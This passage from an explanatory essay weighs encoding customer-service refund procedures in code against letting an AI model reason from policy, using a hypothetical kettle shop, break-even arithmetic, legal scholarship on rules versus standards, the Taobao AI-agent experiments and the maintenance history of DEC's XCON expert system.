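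The chain can limit both problems without encoding the whole procedure. Its software can store the refusal with the order, so that the refusal stands in later conversations unless the customer supplies new evidence or a person reopens the case. The software should also count attempts per order. If the agent correctly refuses a refund for one kettle in nine conversations but grants it in a tenth, the chain has paid a refund it didn't owe, even though the agent was right in 90% of the conversations.

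### When encoding pays for itself

High volume makes small savings valuable, but someone has to pay for the procedure first. Encoding is worth the money if:

*N* × (*s* + *d* × *L*) > *A* + *R*

- *N* is the number of cases of this kind that the company will handle while the procedure is in use.
- *s* is the saving in running costs per case, compared with a model that works from the policy.
- *d* is the reduction in the error rate.
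- *L* is the average loss from an error.
- *A* is the cost of writing and testing the procedure.
- *R* is the cost of all later revisions.

Suppose encoding saves the chain $0.09 a case in model fees and staff time and lowers the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. If an error costs $40 on average, avoiding those errors saves another $0.16 a case (0.004 × $40), for a total of $0.25. If writing and revising the procedure costs $120,000, the chain breaks even after 480,000 cases and is $130,000 ahead after a million.

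The result changes a lot when one of these invented figures does:

| What changes | Benefit per case | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.25 | 480,000 cases |
| A better model cuts the difference in errors to 0.1 points | $0.13 | About 923,000 |
| Encoding doesn't reduce errors at all | $0.09 | About 1.33 million |
| Writing and revisions cost $240,000 | $0.25 | 960,000 |
| Encoding causes 0.3 points more errors | −$0.03 | Never |

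In the last case, higher volume only increases the loss. *Compiled AI* calculated a break-even as low as about 17 cases because it counted only tokens.

The loss from an error includes the money paid out and may also include the time staff spend correcting the error, customers who leave, and legal claims. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), for example, bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm caused by its system. A company in that position has to include injuries in *L*.

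The error rate must also include the chance that the encoded rule is wrong for everyone. If the chain has left out a 0.5% chance of such a mistake, including it would turn the 0.4-point advantage into a 0.1-point disadvantage and raise the break-even to 2.4 million cases. But if a reviewer would catch the mistake within the first 2% of the million cases, it adds only 0.01 points to the expected error rate, and the break-even is about 488,000 cases. A few careful checks in the first week may therefore be worth more than any later improvement to the code.

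### Volume of one kind of case

This condition applies to each type of request separately, though a company can easily apply it to its total volume by mistake. Suppose the chain receives a million requests a year, of which 600,000 are simple returns and the other 400,000 are spread evenly over 200 different problems. At $0.25 a case, encoding simple returns is worth $150,000 a year. Encoding one of the other problems, with 2,000 cases, is worth $500 a year, which would barely cover the cost of a meeting to agree on the rule.

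Having a model write the code lowers *A*, which makes it worthwhile to encode smaller groups of cases, though the company still has to pay for specifying and testing each procedure. Many kinds of case also share some steps. If all 1 million requests begin with an identity check, the cost of encoding that check is spread over all of them, even if the conversations that follow are too varied to encode.

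Test results also apply only to the kind of case tested. Utah's earlier pilot lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class. If they found no errors in 250 blood-pressure prescriptions, that would put an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate for those drugs, but it wouldn't bound the rate for asthma inhalers. Requiring 250 renewals per class takes more checking than requiring 250 overall, but it prevents a common, easy type of prescription from supplying nearly all the evidence.

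### Rules and standards in law

Legal scholars have studied a similar trade-off. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing a law. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge decides much of this afterwards, when applying the standard to what a driver did.

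Rules usually take more effort to create than standards, because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because people have to interpret them before acting and courts have to interpret them again in each dispute. Detailed rules are therefore more likely to be worth the effort when the conduct is frequent, since lawmakers settle the details once and everyone saves the effort of interpretation in every later case. If the conduct is rare, much of the work put into a detailed rule may be wasted.

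The kettle shop faces the same choice between "within 30 days" and "within a reasonable time", but the costs are very different. A judge may need hours to apply a standard, while an agent can do it for a few cents, so the shop may need many more cases than a court would before a rule saves money. Models also make rules cheaper to write, which reduces the number of cases needed.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule with too little detail can cover cases it shouldn't and miss cases it should cover, which is partly why people often object that rules are crude. The shop could keep its rule about unopened boxes and add an exception for damage by the courier. The exception would take work to write and test, so it would be worth adding only if couriers damaged enough boxes.

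The argument also concerns how people behave before any dispute arises. They are more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. A customer who knows about the 30-day limit can send her kettle back on day 28, and the shop doesn't have to decide whether a return on day 38 is reasonable.

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, replied that this kind of economic analysis assumes people respond to laws as rational-choice theory predicts. He still considered incentives but argued that the comparison is more complete if it also includes how people actually behave. Customers may forget a clear deadline or never read it. Under a vaguer standard such as "good condition," a customer will probably judge her own box generously. The chain should therefore compare how many late or doubtful requests it receives under each version of the policy before it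 counts fewer disputes as a saving.

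## What happens when a case does not fit or the rules change

Most customers who ask the kettle shop for a refund on day 31 are simply late. But suppose one was in hospital when the courier left her $64 kettle with a neighbour. She came home four weeks later, and on day 31 she writes that the kettle is the wrong colour and the box is still sealed. The shop's policy gives her 30 days from delivery and doesn't mention illness.

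The shop's web page will refuse her because 31 days is over the 30-day limit, and the form has nowhere to mention the hospital. The shop risks refusing someone its own manager would have paid, and never finding out, because in its records she looks like a customer who forgot.

A model working from the policy can read her explanation, but it's hard to predict what it will do. It might apply the 30-day limit literally, count from the day she got the kettle from her neighbour and refund her, or refer her to a manager, although the policy mentions managers only for refunds over $100. Two customers who were both in hospital could therefore get different answers, and a customer who was never ill could get a refund by inventing a hospital stay. If the refund tool rejects late returns, the model might also promise a refund it can't issue.

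In a mixed system, code counts the days and blocks the automatic refund if the request is late. The model's form also has an entry for anything the customer mentions that the rules don't cover. If the model fills in that entry, the code sends the case to a manager with the customer's message and the delivery date. Customers who are merely late get an immediate refusal.

How well this works depends on how accurately the model fills in that entry. Suppose 1,000 customers ask late, and a manager would accept the reasons of 20 of them. If the model flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, the manager has to read 67 cases, including 49 he or she will reject. The code still refuses two people it shouldn't, but the web page would have refused all 20.

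### Sorting cases at Taobao

Two randomised experiments at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, tested different ways of dividing customer service between people and a model. In early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 fairly new support workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Workers could send, edit or ignore each suggestion, so a person still decided every case.

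Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed about 2.56 million chats. Workers with the AI assistant identified the problem about 8% faster and finished about 1% faster. The share of ratings that were one or two out of five fell by 1.2 percentage points, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. With the assistant, the workers who had previously earned the highest ratings received lower ratings and more repeat contacts. They were handling several chats at once and took longer to return to each one when they had the assistant.

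In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent run some chats itself while workers supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who supervised the agent with 345 who handled every chat themselves. Before each chat began, software decided whether the request was standard enough for the agent. Of 680,676 chats, 39,432 (5.8%) qualified.

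In those chats, handling time fell by 16.8% according to the paper, or about 15.5% if we convert its logarithmic estimate exactly. Ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts within a week didn't change significantly in the main analysis, but an hour-by-hour version showed a statistically significant rise of 2.5 percentage points, so the agent may have solved slightly fewer problems than people did.

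Even among the chats chosen for the agent, a person had to take over nearly two-thirds. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from the start, using exact conversions for the times.

| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Handling time | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software called a worker because the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
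| Software called a worker because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| A worker stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

These rows are less reliable than the overall result because the researchers could match chats only on what they knew at the start. Chats are in the third row because the customer became frustrated, while many of the matched customers probably stayed calm, so some of the drop in ratings would have happened with a human worker too. The chats in the first row went smoothly, so the same problem should make their ratings look better than they would in a fair comparison. Their ratings were still 0.86 lower, and these chats account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's style of communication is the cause.

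The agent finished about 46% of payment chats without help but only about 8% of after-sales chats, which include returns and refunds, according to our calculation from the paper's breakdown by topic. A shop that sorts requests by how standard they look should therefore check what share the agent finishes on each topic.

Sorting also raised ratings by 0.091 among customers whose chats never went to the agent, apparently because workers switched between chats less often. Across all chats, handling time fell by about 3%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

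The experiment can't show whether fixed procedures are better than fresh reasoning, because the workers followed decision trees with set replies and the agent followed standard procedures too. One transcript shows how such procedures can fail. A customer who had paid 653 and got back 598 asked why. The agent sent the prescribed reply that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The experiment also used a 2024 model, and a current one would probably finish more of these chats without a worker.

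### A person, a limited power or a refusal

When a case doesn't fit the procedure, the company can pass it to a person, let a model decide within narrow limits, or refuse. The kettle shop could choose by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the shop free to waive the rule? If not, it should refuse.
2. Would a wrong exception be expensive or hard to undo? If so, a person should decide.
3. Can the agent check the fact that the exception depends on? If not, a person should decide.
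4. Does the same exception keep coming up? If so, the shop should write a rule for it.

If the shop is still undecided after these questions, it can let the model decide within limits. The hospital patient's case is a good candidate because the shop set the 30-day deadline itself, the refund is $64, the kettle would come back sealed, and she can send a discharge letter. The shop could let the model extend the deadline by up to 14 days for illness, once per customer, on refunds up to $100. Code would enforce those limits, and the model would judge only the letter and the reason.

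Her sister's request to see the order while she is in hospital fails the first question. The identity check protects the patient, so the shop shouldn't waive it for a caller with a convincing story.

*When AI Decides*, by Fang, Yuan and Zhang, describes an e-commerce platform's experiment with nearly a million customers. An AI system with limited authority offered some of them a partial refund without requiring a return. The others had to return the product for a full refund.

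Models need such limits partly because they tend to offer money too early. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, which simulated customer complaints, agents often offered compensation before they understood what had gone wrong. They did better when they had all the facts from the start. Offering more didn't guarantee a better result, as Qwen3-32B offered about 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored lower for fairness.

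GPT-5's fairness score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5 when the agents received guidance on how to handle a complaint, although it offered slightly less money. GPT-5 was also the main judge, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved almost as much. Adding example cases to the guidance removed most of GPT-5's improvement. A standard way of gathering the facts can therefore help with an unusual complaint, even if nobody can set the decision in advance.

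If a person has to decide a case, the agent should hand it over early. At Taobao, ratings held up when software called a worker because the request was beyond the agent, but not when it waited for signs of frustration. Workers sent an average of about 8.9 messages after those later handovers, compared with 10.0. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of saving the conversation and made less effort, though there may also have been less left to discuss. The hospital patient explains her situation in her first message, so the shop has no reason to wait until she is angry. The worker who takes over must have the authority to make an exception, or the patient will have waited only to hear the same refusal.

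### What it took to maintain XCON

If the shop writes a rule for every exception, it will have more and more rules to maintain. The rules also add branches to the procedure, and Schabert and Peters found that step-by-step delivery lost the most accuracy on branching procedures.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, learned that a large set of rules can take a lot of work. In the 1980s it used XCON, an expert system, which is a program that applies specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Customers ordered computers by choosing from many parts, some of which didn't work together. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and planned where everything went in the cabinets.

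Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON and delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit writes that most of XCON's maintainers were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over, by which time XCON had about 1,000 rules. DEC later set up a training programme for maintainers, which consisted of a 14-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

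XCON had 2,500 rules by about 1984 and 6,200 a few years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC began writing a successor in a new language, RIME, designed to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of XCON's approach.

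Consistency is hard to maintain because this kind of system can apply any rule whose conditions match. Someone who adds a rule for a new disk drive may not know that an old rule also matches the same order.

XCON's history shows how much work rules can take to maintain, but it's weaker evidence for leaving everything to a model. Many of the rule changes followed changes in DEC's products, and a written policy would have needed them too. A language model can now draft and test many of the edits that DEC's engineers had to make by hand, but someone still has to notice that a product or policy has changed and decide what the new rule should be. This is easy for a shop with four rules, but a company with thousands has to include this work in the cost of revisions when deciding whether encoding is worthwhile.

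### A new rule, a new request and a new model

The table shows what the shop would have to edit and retest after three kinds of change.

| Change | Encoded procedure | Model re-deriving from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule: 45 days instead of 30 | Edit the limit everywhere the code or a stored message uses it. Retest days 45 and 46. | Edit the policy text. Rerun a broad set of cases several times each. |
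| A new kind of request: trading in old kettles | Write and test a new procedure. Retest how the system sorts existing requests. | Add the rules and any new tool. Test trade-ins and the requests they resemble. |
| A replacement model | Leave the code alone. Retest every form the model fills in and every message it writes. | Adjust the prompt if necessary. Retest everything. |

A new rule is usually easiest to check in code, but a programmer can miss a copy of the old limit. If the exchange procedure still has its own 30-day limit, a customer on day 40 could get a refund but couldn't exchange the kettle for a different colour. Contradictory policy text causes similar problems for a model. Under either design, someone must also decide whether the new limit applies to kettles that arrived before the change.

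A new kind of request, such as a trade-in, is harder for an encoded procedure. Until the shop writes a procedure for trade-ins, its software has to pass them to a person. If the software treats them as returns, it will refuse every one, because a used kettle isn't in a sealed box. A model can respond sensibly on the first day, perhaps by explaining that it has no rules for trade-ins, but it might also invent a price. The shop could have the model recognise trade-ins and pass them to staff for the first few weeks, then encode the steps once staff have settled on them.

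An encoded procedure works better when the company replaces its model, because the code still applies the same limits and the company has to retest only the jobs the model still does. If the model works out the procedure afresh for each case, the new model could decide any case differently.

Wang and colleagues provide a little evidence about replacing a model in a narrow job. They used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to label chats, for example by how much empathy a worker showed, then gave the same instructions to another Qwen model. The two models' labels had a Cohen's kappa above 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

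A kappa of 0.80 is high, but it leaves room for many differences. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so a kappa of 0.80 would mean that two models agree 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5). If the kettle shop's old and new models disagreed about one box in ten, many customers would notice. The shop should therefore keep a set of real messages with the correct readings and test any new model on them before switching.

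### Who notices that the procedure is wrong

Besides tests, the shop needs staff who notice mistakes in the procedure. People often worry that strict checklists make work more consistent but make workers less likely to catch errors in the checklist.

de Treville, Antonakis and Edelson (2005), in *Can standard operating procedures be motivating?*, discuss a related problem in factories. They accept that required procedures can improve results in repetitive manufacturing, but describe the effect on workers' motivation, and through it their creativity, as controversial. They suggest that it depends on whether the written procedure is accurate and whether workers help to develop it. This is an argument about motivation rather than a count of missed errors, so it supports the worry only indirectly.

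The shop has a practical reason to let the people who handle exceptions help write the rules. A manager who has approved every hospital patient's request for three months probably knows better than anyone that the 30 days should start when the patient gets home. If she can propose that change and see it in the next version of the code, she has a reason to report the next bad rule too.
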